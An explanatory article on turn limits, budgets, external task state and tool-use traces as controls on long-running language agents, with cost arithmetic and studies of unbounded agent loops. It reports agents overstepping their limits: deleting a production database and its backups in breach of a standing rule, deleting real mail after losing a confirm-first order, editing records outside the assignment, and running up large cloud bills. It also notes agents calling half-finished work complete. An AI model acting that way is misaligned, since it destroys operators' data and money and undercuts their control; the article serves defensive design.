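# Iteration limits, external task state and tool-use traces as safety controls on long-running language agents

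## How a long-running agent works and how it runs away

A language agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes a task. Companies use such agents to write software, keep accounts and run experiments, and a single task can now run for hours or days unsupervised. In some runs, the agent repeats a failing step, spends far more than the work is worth, or changes things outside its assignment. Operators have three main ways to contain agents: a limit on how long the agent may continue, a written record of the task kept outside the model, and a log of everything the agent does with its tools. The effectiveness of each depends on how the loop works and what goes wrong in it.

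### One turn of the loop

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to reconcile the company's ledger with its bank statements and not to change any closed account. The agent has four tools, which let it search the ledger, read the bank statements, post a correcting entry and message the accountant.

The run begins in the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness combines the operator's standing instructions, the accountant's request and a description of each tool into one text and sends it to the model. The model can only produce text, so to search the ledger for unmatched entries in March it writes a tool call, a structured request that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness checks the request against the permissions the operator has set, runs the search and appends the result to the text, which completes one turn. It then sends the longer text back to the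 model, which might next look up one of the unmatched payments in the bank statements. If a call fails, the harness appends an error message instead of a result.

A run ends when the model produces a final answer with no tool call, or when the harness stops calling the model. The work is often incomplete when the model gives a final answer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists declaring a half-finished job done among the typical failures, along with losing track of an earlier decision and drifting from the goal. It defines a task as a desired end state and a checkable criterion of completion. For the ledger, the criterion could be that every line of the bank statement either matches an entry or appears on a list of exceptions, which a short program can check without using the model.

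Because the harness executes the actions the model proposes, a limit that must hold whatever the model produces has to be enforced by the harness or by the systems behind the tools. A sentence in the instructions, such as the accountant's order about closed accounts, cannot guarantee this because it is only part of the text the model reads.

The ordered sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results is the run's trajectory. The model keeps no memory of it between calls, so the harness resends it with every call, and the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads grows much faster than the number of turns. If the opening text has *c* tokens and each turn adds *k* more, the model reads *c* + (*i* − 1)*k* tokens on turn *i* and *nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns. With an opening of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per turn, the model reads 95,000 tokens over ten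 turns and 5.45 million over a hundred, about 57 times as many. Providers usually charge less for text that they have recently processed, which lowers the bill, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns.

The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can read in one call, and a long run overflows it. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the older text with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. In the ledger run, the order about closed accounts is in the oldest part of the text. If the summary omits the order and nothing puts it back, the model never sees it again. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* that compaction can erase constraints while the run continues with no error message.

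### How long agents work unattended

Published figures on "long" tasks measure at least three things. Chen and colleagues count the sequential decisions a task requires. Capability tests usually measure how long the task would take a skilled person. The most direct measure for supervision is clock time, meaning how long the agent works before it stops or a person steps in.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only about one stretch in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes by the time Anthropic published in February. The data cover interactive sessions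 with one product and leave out agents that work without a user present, which presumably run longest.

Anthropic calls each of these stretches a "turn", although one may contain dozens of passes through the loop. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by telemetry analysts at jellyfishresearch, uses the word in much the same way, for everything that happens between two human inputs. "Turn" can also mean one model call and its tool calls. If a harness allows fifty turns in this narrower sense, the agent may use them all within a single turn in Anthropic's sense.

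Anthropic also measured how closely people supervise agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong, which works only while someone is monitoring the agent.

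Figures for how long tasks would take a person are much higher, and are easy to misread as the agent's running time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that this figure describes the difficulty of the task, and that the model may run for far less time. The same caution applies to a newer result. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

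The longest runs last for days. Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce describe a ten-day campaign in which an agent reproduced a published reinforcement learning result while a person checked in once a day. The harness woke the main session 211 times, and the session's context was reset 47 times. The main session delegated work to 438 worker sessions, referred 25 matters to the person in charge, and used 2,215 of the 3,000 GPU-hours permitted. The team presents this single deployment as proof that such a run is possible and makes no claim about how often one would succeed.

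They also offer a useful way to judge whether a run is long, by comparing its length with four quantities: how much fits in the context window, how long one process stays alive, how often a person checks on it, and how often some component fails. A run that outlasts all four will at some point lose text, restart, go unwatched and hit an error, possibly all in one night. The engineering guide *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, published in November 2026, likewise covers tasks that take days or weeks and what the harness must do so that they survive failures.

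### Four kinds of runaway behaviour

Runaway behaviour occurs when a run continues or expands beyond what its task or its operator's authority justifies. A long or expensive run is not necessarily a runaway. If the ledger agent matches one bank-statement line per turn, it needs 4,000 turns to match 4,000 lines, and all of them are justified. The ten-day campaign was long, but it stayed under its cap and brought reserved decisions to a person. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Such spending can be deliberate. In a milder case, Fortune (2026) interviewed a chief executive whose agent had spent $1,000 over one weekend, which he found "pretty annoying". The agent had been working on what he gave it, but it had no spending limit.

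The simplest kind of runaway is the no-progress loop, in which repeated turns bring the task no closer to completion. The ledger agent reaches an entry with an unreadable date, calls the tool that reads dates, receives an error and calls the tool again with the same argument. After 300 turns the ledger is unchanged. The agent has not started other agents, acted outside its job or touched the closed accounts. If the calls cost little, the loop wastes only an afternoon.

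Work or spending can also multiply while every step succeeds. Suppose the harness lets the ledger agent start sub-agents, which each take on part of the job. It starts one for each of 40 accounts, and each of those starts one for every month of the year. All 520 sub-agents match payments correctly, but one agent could have finished the job by evening. A check for repetition would miss this because nothing repeats. An operator who watches only the bill can also miss a whole day of multiplying expense. When an agent starts a new machine on Amazon's cloud, the activity log shows it within minutes, but the cost reaches the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026).

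Scope overrun is purposeful action beyond what the agent was asked or allowed to do, and it can happen very quickly. Suppose the ledger agent, while matching payments, finds that one supplier's bank details look out of date and corrects the supplier's record. This takes two turns and costs a few cents. The correction may be right, but the accountant asked for a reconciliation and gave the agent no authority over supplier records. ITPro reported a far more damaging case, based on the account of Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The company's coding agent (the Cursor tool running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in a test environment when it met a mismatched credential. To fix this, it used an access token to delete the company's production database and all its volume-level backups. The deletion took a single call and nine seconds, so a cap of ten turns or one dollar would probably not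 have prevented it.

In the remaining kind of runaway, the agent breaks an instruction it was given long before. The ledger agent's job is to post corrections, but the accountant has ordered it to leave closed accounts alone. On turn 20 the order is still in its context, and the agent obeys it. By turn 400 compaction has dropped the order, and the agent posts a correction to a closed account as it would to any other. The action is wrong only because it breaks that order; the agent is still making progress, spending normally and using the tool for its intended purpose.

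Something similar happened to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, in February 2026. As ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, retells it, Yue had told an agent built on the OpenClaw software to confirm before acting. The agent worked on a small dummy inbox but began deleting mail from the real one without asking, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. A short trial could not have revealed this fault, which appears only once there is enough text to push the instruction out of the agent's context.

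The PocketOS deletion also involved a standing rule. ICAEW reports that when Crane asked for a reason, the agent quoted its rule against destructive commands and admitted to breaking it. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. But if the rule was in the context all along, the agent could read the instruction it broke, whereas Yue's agent had apparently lost its instruction. Restoring a lost instruction might therefore have saved Yue's mail without preventing the PocketOS deletion.

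### The $50,000 ledger

Real incidents often combine several of these kinds. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) is the original source for a 2026 incident involving a ledger. The report collects observations from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, and from Google's threat analysts. Pogorelec (2026) brought the case to wider notice on Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) sets out the sequence of events in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

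An unnamed global financial-services company was using an agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger, and let it read and change records in the internal billing databases. The agent came upon a corrupted null value, a field that should have been empty but held damaged data, and called a formatting tool to handle it. When the tool failed, the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction, making a burst of paid calls at each attempt. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved, whereas much of Mandiant's report deals with criminals who steal AI credentials or trick agents into misusing their permissions.

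The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at a little over three dollars a call. Few models could complete a full turn four times a second, so each turn probably set off many calls, or many ran in parallel. The agent was therefore caught in a no-progress loop, and its spending multiplied inside it. A limit on turns might have allowed a large bill before it took effect, depending on how many calls each turn set off.

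Churchill, whose firm runs its own agents unattended for days, blames two missing controls. One is a limit that the software checks before each paid call, so that the run stops at perhaps the two-hundredth. The other is a rule that the agent must stop and report an error it cannot resolve. His strongest argument is that the disrupted transactions were a separate fault, caused by the agent's write access to live business rather than by the loop. An agent with permission only to propose corrections would still have wasted money on the bad record, but it could not have changed a transaction. Churchill gives a dollar figure for the waste but none for the disruption. Evidence on runaway agents typically has this gap because the bill is easy to count.

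Such stories also don't show how common these failures are, because nobody publishes the successful runs alongside them. Anthropic's study offers a partial measure. In a sample of 500,000 times people interrupted Claude Code, 17% were because the agent was "slow, hanging, or excessive". The category is loose, since a slow agent may be working properly, and Claude itself did the sorting. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That share is reassuring for most purposes, but a single call caused the damage at PocketOS.

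### Three controls and their targets

A tool-use trace is a time-ordered record of each tool call with its arguments, result and authorisation. It is meant mainly to address scope overrun, because a person or a monitoring program can use it to compare what the agent did with what it had permission to do. External task state consists of plans, progress, constraints and results kept in files or databases outside the context window. It is meant to address the broken instruction, and also the loop that arises when an agent no longer has a record of what it has already tried. An iteration limit is a maximum number of turns that the harness enforces, and it is meant to stop the no-progress loop. A budget is a related control that sets a maximum on money, tokens, time or sub-agents, and it is meant to limit work and spending that multiply.

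## What an iteration limit guarantees

An iteration limit is a counter in the harness. The harness adds one to it before each call to the model and ends the run when the count reaches a maximum, *N*, that the operator has chosen:

```
turns = 0
while true:
    if turns == N:
        stop("turn limit reached")
    turns = turns + 1
    reply = call_model(context)
    if reply has no tool calls:
        return reply
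    results = run_permitted(reply.tool_calls)
    context = context + reply + results
```

An iteration limit guarantees that the loop runs for at most *N* turns, however badly the model misjudges its own progress. The code raises the count by one on each turn, nothing lowers it, and the harness stops calling the model once the count reaches *N*. With *N* set to 50, a ledger agent that keeps retrying an unreadable date stops after 50 turns.

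The guarantee holds only while the model cannot change the count. A counter in a file that the agent can edit is little better than a written instruction to stop after 50 turns. Restarts can also defeat the limit, because a count kept only in a program's memory returns to zero when the program crashes. In Salesforce's ten-day campaign, a limit of 100 turns per waking would have allowed the main session 21,100 turns over its 211 wakings. An operator who wants to limit the whole campaign must therefore store the count where it survives a restart.

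An iteration limit guarantees only that the agent runs for at most *N* turns. The task may be unfinished by then, and a single turn can contain many tool calls. If each turn in the $50,000 ledger incident set off 300 calls, a limit of 50 turns would have allowed 15,000 calls before stopping the agent.

### Choosing what to count

A harness can put the same kind of limit on other quantities. Whichever it counts, something else remains free to grow.

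| Limit on | What it bounds | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Model calls in one loop | Tool calls per turn, spending |
| Tool calls | Requests to outside systems | The effect of each request |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Charges for tools and rented machines |
| Money | Charges that the harness can see | Charges on other accounts, or ones that arrive late |
| Clock time | How long the run lasts | Anything fast or parallel |
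| Recursion depth | How many levels of agents can start further agents | The number of agents at each level |
| Sub-agents | How many helpers the run can start | The work each helper does |

Recursion depth is the least intuitive of these limits because even a low one can permit many agents. If every agent may start *b* others and the limit allows *d* levels, the run can contain *b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sub-agents. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, which documents the company's system for running agents on software projects, warns of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. That makes 12 agents after two levels and 363 after five. A depth limit of two would permit all 520 sub-agents in the earlier ledger example. GitHub instead limits how many agents a workflow can assign. The default is one, which allows a chain of agents to grow longer but prevents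 it from branching.

Money is the unit most operators care about, but it is hard to cap exactly because the price of a model call is unknown until the model finishes writing. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from agents to model providers, uses the usual compromise of comparing a session's spending with the budget before each call and adding the call's cost afterwards. In the example in its *Agent Iteration Budgets*, a session with a $5.00 budget stops at $5.0032.

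If calls run one at a time, spending can exceed the budget by at most the price of one call. Parallel calls can exceed it by much more, because several may pass the budget check before the cost of any of them is recorded. If *B* is the budget, *m* the most a call can cost and *k* the number of calls in progress at once, total spending can reach *B* + *km*. Forty sub-agents making 50-cent calls could spend $25 on a $5 budget. A harness can prevent this overspending by reserving each call's maximum price before sending it, then releasing what the call does not use.

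A budget also has to include the work an agent delegates. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that can limit a run by turns, tokens or clock time and that counts every sub-agent's resource use toward the main agent's total. If sub-agents' use were not counted, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens could start ten sub-agents with 100,000 tokens each.

Even limits with similar names count different things. In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, developers describe an agent as a graph of steps. LangChain defines the framework's `recursionLimit` setting as a cap on "super-steps", not recursion depth. In each super-step, the framework runs whatever steps are due, in parallel if there are several. In the forum post *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls hadn't reached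 a limit of 50. Another forum member, pawel-twardziak, worked out from the source code that each model call takes one super-step, as does each batch of parallel tool calls, so the run used about 34 super-steps.

Code added to an agent can also use up super-steps. A simple agent can make 25 model calls within 50 super-steps. By pawel-twardziak's calculation, adding one step at the start of the run and another before every model call reduces that to 16. A developer who adds a routine check to the loop may therefore unintentionally shorten every run.

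OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, counts turns the same way as the pseudocode above, according to OpenAI's *Runner*. Tessl's *Core agents*, an independent copy of the SDK's reference material from late 2025, lists a default limit of ten turns.

| Software | Setting | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for JavaScript | `recursionLimit` | 25 super-steps | Raises the error `GraphRecursionError` |
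| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | 10 turns | Raises the error `MaxTurnsExceeded`, or returns an answer the developer prepared |
| LiteLLM | `max_iterations` | Off | Refuses further model calls in the session |
| LiteLLM | `max_budget_per_session` | Off | Refuses further model calls in the session |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | `timeout-minutes` | 20 minutes | Ends the agent's step |

Defaults this low suit short tasks, but an agent can reach them while working properly. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* tells developers who see the error to look for an accidental cycle. It also says that complex graphs may reach the default naturally, and shows how to raise the limit to 1,000. The effect of low limits on task success is separate from what they guarantee.

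### Whether the limit covers the loop

Suppose the ledger agent has a limit of 50 turns, and a second program checks its work and restarts the agent if the books do not balance. Each attempt stays within the limit, but nothing limits the number of attempts. If the agent cannot repair a damaged record, the program will restart the agent indefinitely. A maximum of five attempts would cap the total at 250 turns.

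Bound coverage means that a limit applies to the path that actually repeats. In this example, the inner loop has it and the outer one does not. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program called IAL-Scan to find uncovered loops in the source code of agents, without running them. ("IAL" stands for infinite agentic loop.)

IAL-Scan first translates a project into a common set of elements: the points that determine whether to continue, calls to models and tools, places where stored text accumulates, exits and limits. This step is necessary because frameworks can create repetition without a visible loop in the code. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can connect the tools back to the model in a single line.

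IAL-Scan then builds a graph of which elements can lead to which others, and searches it for groups whose members can all reach one another, since a run can loop within any such group. IAL-Scan keeps a group if a run can enter it from the agent's starting point and if looping through it triggers agent actions, makes costly calls or adds to the stored text.

The next step determines what ends the repetition. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a bound. For example, Bisheng, one of the projects examined, keeps calling the model for as long as it requests tools such as web search, and nothing forces the loop to stop. A fixed limit counts only if it applies to the repeating path or to the whole scope around it. Finally, a language model filters out unlikely candidates, and two of the researchers inspect the rest.

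Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 of them as failures, in 47 projects.

Retries without a limit were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. A project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan, discards any error in reading the answer, and asks again until it succeeds, so it will keep running as long as the model produces malformed plans. Another 16 cases were loops in which the model could keep requesting tools. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, so each failure also makes the next call's input longer. In 14 cases, several agents could talk to one another with no limit on the number of messages. The remaining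 21 were workflow cycles, messages that re-entered the system, and feedback through delegation or evaluation.

The six false alarms show how hard it is to judge coverage from code. All six projects contained a real loop, but each also had an effective limit that IAL-Scan had not recognised, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Missed failures are harder to count. Two general language-model searches of the 264 projects with candidates turned up seven failures that IAL-Scan had not found. Results also differed when the researchers repeated the whole procedure, because the language-model filter varied. The first run covered all 68 confirmed failures, the second 64 and the third 60.

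IAL-Scan cannot detect a loop that has a limit but achieves nothing. If the ledger agent has a limit of 1,000 turns and spends all of them asking for the same unreadable date, IAL-Scan still counts its loop as covered. Hou and colleagues explicitly exclude such behaviour because the code does not show whether a future turn will be useful. Detecting it requires monitoring the agent as it runs.

The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but this is not an estimate of how common the failure is. The sample consists of public Python applications that use one of eight frameworks and have at least one star on GitHub, and companies' private agents may be quite different. The researchers also did not check for missed failures in the 6,285 projects where the code analysis found no candidates. A "confirmed" failure means that they judged from reading the code that a loop could continue without limit,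 not that any agent ever did so. The study lists exhausted budgets, overloaded model services, full context windows and used-up quotas for outside tools as consequences, but it does not measure damage to data or people.

Static analysis can also fail to detect that a limit in the settings does not apply when the agent runs. Bernstein, a program that launches coding agents, lets the user set a maximum number of turns for a task. According to Bernstein's *MAX TURNS*, if the component that connects it to a particular agent does not support the setting, Bernstein logs a warning and runs the task with a number it calculates itself. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports that a LangGraph limit of 100 worked on the developer's own computer, but the hosted version still stopped at 25. Stopping too early is the safer error, but the setting did not control the run in this case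 either.

Limits may also fail to cover a long run. LiteLLM's session counters expire after an hour by default, so a longer run may receive a fresh allowance. GitHub's `stop-after` setting can end a workflow's permission to run after, say, 48 hours, but it takes effect only when an agent job is about to start. Stopping a job already in progress requires the separate timeout. Spending limits have failed in practice too. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, dev112 (2026) reports that a session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, kept spending money after reaching its subscription limit.

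### Whether fewer turns mean less harm

A limit that covers the right loop bounds the length of the run. To treat it as protection against harm, an operator needs a further argument:

1. An agent does harm only through its actions, and it acts only during turns.
2. The limit allows at most *N* turns.
3. Each turn carries the same chance, *h*, of a harmful act, whatever happened on earlier turns.
4. Therefore a lower limit means a lower chance of harm.

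The arithmetic is simple. The chance of getting through one turn without harm is 1 − *h*, so the chance of getting through *n* turns is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one harmful act is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *h* is 0.001, the risk is about 9.5% over 100 turns and 63% over 1,000. To keep the risk below 1%, the operator would have to stop the agent after ten turns.

These figures only illustrate the formula and are not measurements. Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible can't be used as *h*, because some irreversible actions, such as sending an email the user asked for, are usually harmless. Turns may also be the wrong unit. In nirgi's run, 17 model calls led to 60 tool calls. If the danger lies in the tool calls, a turn with four of them is nearly four times as risky as a turn with one.

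The assumption of a constant chance is also false for most agents. A more general formula lets the chance differ from turn to turn. If *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of harm on turn *i*, given that none has occurred before, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *h*<sub>*n*</sub>).

A limit of *N* turns removes only the risk from turns after *N*, so its value depends on when the dangerous turns occur. Suppose the ledger agent is safe for 400 turns, then compaction drops the instruction about closed accounts, and each later turn carries a 1% chance of harm. A 500-turn run has a 63% risk of harm, which a 300-turn limit eliminates. Suppose instead that only the first ten turns are dangerous, while the agent is finding out what its credentials can do, and each carries a 1% chance of harm. The risk is about 9.6%, and a 300-turn limit does not reduce it. The single-call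 deletion at PocketOS resembles the second case.

The turns of one run are also not independent of each other. The permissions, instructions or task often make a whole run dangerous or safe. If one run in ten has a badly configured agent with a 1% chance of harm per turn, and the other nine carry no risk, the average chance of harm on the first turn is again one in a thousand. But over 1,000 turns the risk is only about 10%, because nine runs in ten never cause harm. Cutting the limit from 1,000 turns to 100 lowers the risk to 6.3%, whereas under the simple formula it would fall from 63% to 9.5%. In such a case, finding the faulty configuration would help far more than shortening every run.

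Even if *h* is constant, a limit may not lower the total risk, because operators will often restart an agent that reaches its limit with work left over. Ten runs of 100 turns contain the same 1,000 turns as one long run and carry the same 63% risk. The limit lowers the risk only if the remaining work goes undone or if something safer happens at the break, such as a person checking the agent's work so far.

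The first premise fails when an agent's actions have effects that continue after its last turn. In May 2026, an agent asked to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. The blog post *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent wrote that its user, JertLinc, wanted an index of the network by the following week because the agent's key to Amazon's cloud service would expire then. JertLinc shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

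Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the agent had rented five machines with 48 processors each, with no spending cap, for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Five machines running for a day would need to cost about $54 an hour each to produce the $6,531 bill, many times what Amazon charges for that size. The likely explanation, according to Cross, is that the agent repeated failed deployments, and each attempt started another set of machines and load balancers. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so the details deserve some caution.

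A turn limit might have prevented some of the repeated deployments, but it could not have switched off a machine that the agent had already rented. Rented machines cost money by the hour whether or not the agent is running. The DN42 agent needed a limit on the cloud account itself that restricted the number and size of machines its key could start. JertLinc reached a similar conclusion and promised to replace the agent with a smaller one with a restricted key and a strict limit on scanning speed.

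### What a stop leaves behind

A turn limit can stop an agent partway through a task and leave its work inconsistent. If the ledger agent is moving a payment between two accounts and posts the debit on its last permitted turn, it never posts the credit, and the books no longer balance. A turn limit at least takes effect between turns, after the tool calls have returned. A time limit can interrupt a call, and the harness may then be unable to determine whether the entry reached the ledger.

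One remedy is to make related changes a transaction, which a database completes either in full or not at all. The ledger tool could accept the debit and credit as one request, so that the agent cannot be stopped between them. GitHub instead gives its agents read-only access. They can only propose changes, which a separate system checks and carries out. If the 20-minute timeout ends the agent's step, the agent cannot leave a write of its own half finished.

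Programs that the agent started may also keep running after it stops. In Prime Agent, a background service runs the sessions, and an agent continues to work after the person watching it disconnects. This is useful on a long job, but closing the window does not stop the agent. A harness needs a list of the processes, sub-agents and rented machines that belong to a run, and it must stop each one and confirm that it has stopped. Otherwise, the ledger agent's sub-agents could keep posting corrections after the main agent had stopped.

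A run that reaches its limit can also easily lose its results. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer complains that they could not retrieve the final output or the last tool result after an agent built with OpenAI's SDK reached its limit. The developer caught the error and tried one more turn, but got the same error. Saved state can prevent this loss, but it does not restore everything. When Prime Agent recovers a session, it restores the history and some values in memory, but external processes have to be created again.

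How much of the work survives depends partly on how the harness ends the run. By default, both LangGraph and OpenAI's SDK raise an exception, which halts the program unless the surrounding code handles it. No one will mistake an exception for a finished job. In LangGraph, a developer can still recover the partial work by saving the state after each super-step or by receiving it as the run proceeds.

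The harness can instead force a final answer. OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how to replace the exception with a prepared message: "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." A person will understand this, but another program may accept it as an ordinary result, so the harness should also mark the run as incomplete. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a more useful option in LangGraph for Python, where the program can read how many steps remain and return its current state before the error occurs. If the model writes the closing answer, it may describe a half-finished reconciliation as complete, so the harness should attach its own list of the entries the agent posted.

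Pausing the run and handing it over to a person keeps the most options open. The harness saves the state and stops making calls, and someone decides whether to continue, change the task or undo the work. OpenAI's SDK can pause a run while a person approves a tool call and resume it later, and a LangGraph run with saved state can continue under a higher limit. The person needs to know what the agent completed, what it was in the middle of and what is still running. If they let it continue, they should grant a fixed number of further turns. Code that catches the limit error and automatically resumes every time recreates the problem Hou and colleagues warn about, an outer loop that the limit doesn't cover.

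A paused agent can't continue until somebody answers. If the ledger agent stops at two in the morning while it holds a lock on the accounts, nobody can post an entry until the accountant arrives. The harness should release such locks before it waits, and when the agent resumes, it must check whether the ledger has changed.

Whoever continues the work must also handle calls whose outcome is unknown. If the connection failed while the agent was posting a correction, repeating the call could enter the correction twice, and skipping it could leave it out. The standard solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to the request before the first attempt. The ledger system records the label with the entry and, if the same label arrives again, returns the earlier result without posting anything. The harness must save the label before it sends the request, or after a crash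 it could make a new label for the same correction.

Retries need their own limit, which multiplies the number of attempts the other limits allow. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* describes software that keeps workflows running despite failures and lets developers set a timeout and retry policy for each step. If the policy allows five attempts per tool call, a run of 50 turns with one call each can make up to 250 attempts.

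Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. A database can do this easily for a transaction it has not yet completed. Once the transaction is complete, someone has to make a compensating change, such as an entry that reverses the mistaken correction, and other people may have acted on the error in the meantime. Restoring an agent's saved state neither rolls back the transaction nor makes the compensating change. When OpenAI's SDK retries after certain errors, for example, it tries to remove recently saved messages to avoid duplicates in the conversation, but this has no effect on an entry the agent has already posted. Some actions cannot be reversed, such as sending a message that someone has since read or permanently deleting a backup. For those, the harness has to require permission before the call.

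## What limits cost in finished work

Stopping an agent early saves money, but it can also lose a result the agent was about to reach. Each turn usually costs more than the one before it, so skipping the later turns saves more than their proportional share of the run's cost.

### Why later turns cost more

Because the harness resends the whole trajectory on every turn, the model has the most to read on the last ones. In the earlier example of a run that opens with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per turn, it reads 54,000 tokens on the fiftieth turn and 104,000 on the hundredth. Over the first 50 turns, the total is

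50 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (50 × 49)/2 = 1,475,000 tokens,

so the second fifty account for almost three-quarters of the 5.45 million tokens read over 100 turns. Real runs reach similar totals. In *FrontierSmith* (2026), a project that generates open-ended programming problems, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 113 turns and 6.3 million tokens. The formula gives 6.9 million for a run of that length.

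These totals overstate the bill, because providers cache recently processed text and charge less to reuse it. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 100-turn run costs the same as 639,000 full-price tokens, and the 50-turn run the same as 196,000. Caching cuts the cost of the longer run by a factor of 8.5, but doubling the number of turns still multiplies the cost of reading by 3.3, compared with 3.7 without caching.

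In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) applied this correction to 600 published runs by coding agents, 150 for each combination of two harnesses and two open-weight models. They reconstructed what the model read on each turn and simulated the cache. About 98.6% of the input came from the cache, so a calculation at full price overstated the cost by a factor of about 7.1. That factor assumes nearly ideal caching, and it falls to 4.0 if the cache is 90% efficient and to 1.45 at 50%. Real caches discard text after a while, so if a ledger agent waits overnight for the accountant's answer, its operator may pay full price for the whole context the next morning.

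The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average length of a tool result explained only 4%. The longest tenth of runs had a median of 168 turns, against 36 for the shortest tenth, and cost seven times as much even though their tool results were about half as long. Kumar and Pandey point out that part of this is arithmetic, because the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its turns. They also stress that they have not shown that turns can be removed without losing solutions.

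The people who compiled the runs wanted training data, so they discarded every run that had reached its maximum number of turns, including any that had fixed the problem. The remaining data show what long runs cost, but not how many solutions are lost when a limit ends a run.

### Turn limits on a hundred coding tasks

In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2026) measured that loss on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. The agent writes a patch, which is a change to the project's code, and the patch counts as solving the task if it passes a set of tests.

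They first ran the agent with three different models and no turn limit, and recorded how many turns each task took. They then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those counts. The limits for Claude 4 Sonnet were 44, 52 and 64 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro had used fewer turns, so its limits ranged from 19 to about 45. After each tool result, the harness showed the agent how many turns it had left. In two further experiments, the agent started with a lower limit and received a one-time extension to the next percentile if it ran out.

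The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost of attempting all 100.

| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
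| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |

Among the fixed limits, Gao and Peng recommend the 75th percentile. At that limit, Claude's solve rate fell from 75% to 71% and GPT 4.1's from 62% to 57%, while Gemini's rose from 63% to 65%. Costs fell by 24% for Claude, 38% for GPT 4.1 and 68% for Gemini.

Much of Gemini's expense came from the last turns. The limit cut its turns by 28% but its input tokens by 65%. Google also charged twice the input rate for requests over 200,000 tokens. The bill for the limited runs matches the lower rate to the cent, so the limit apparently eliminated every request of that size.

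Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on the value of a solution. With Claude, the limit saved $138 and lost four solutions, or about $35 per lost solution. With GPT 4.1, it saved about $25 per lost solution. A company that would otherwise pay a programmer to fix the bug might prefer to let the agent continue. Gao and Peng switched caching off to keep the comparison simple, so an operator who uses caching would save less money per lost solution.

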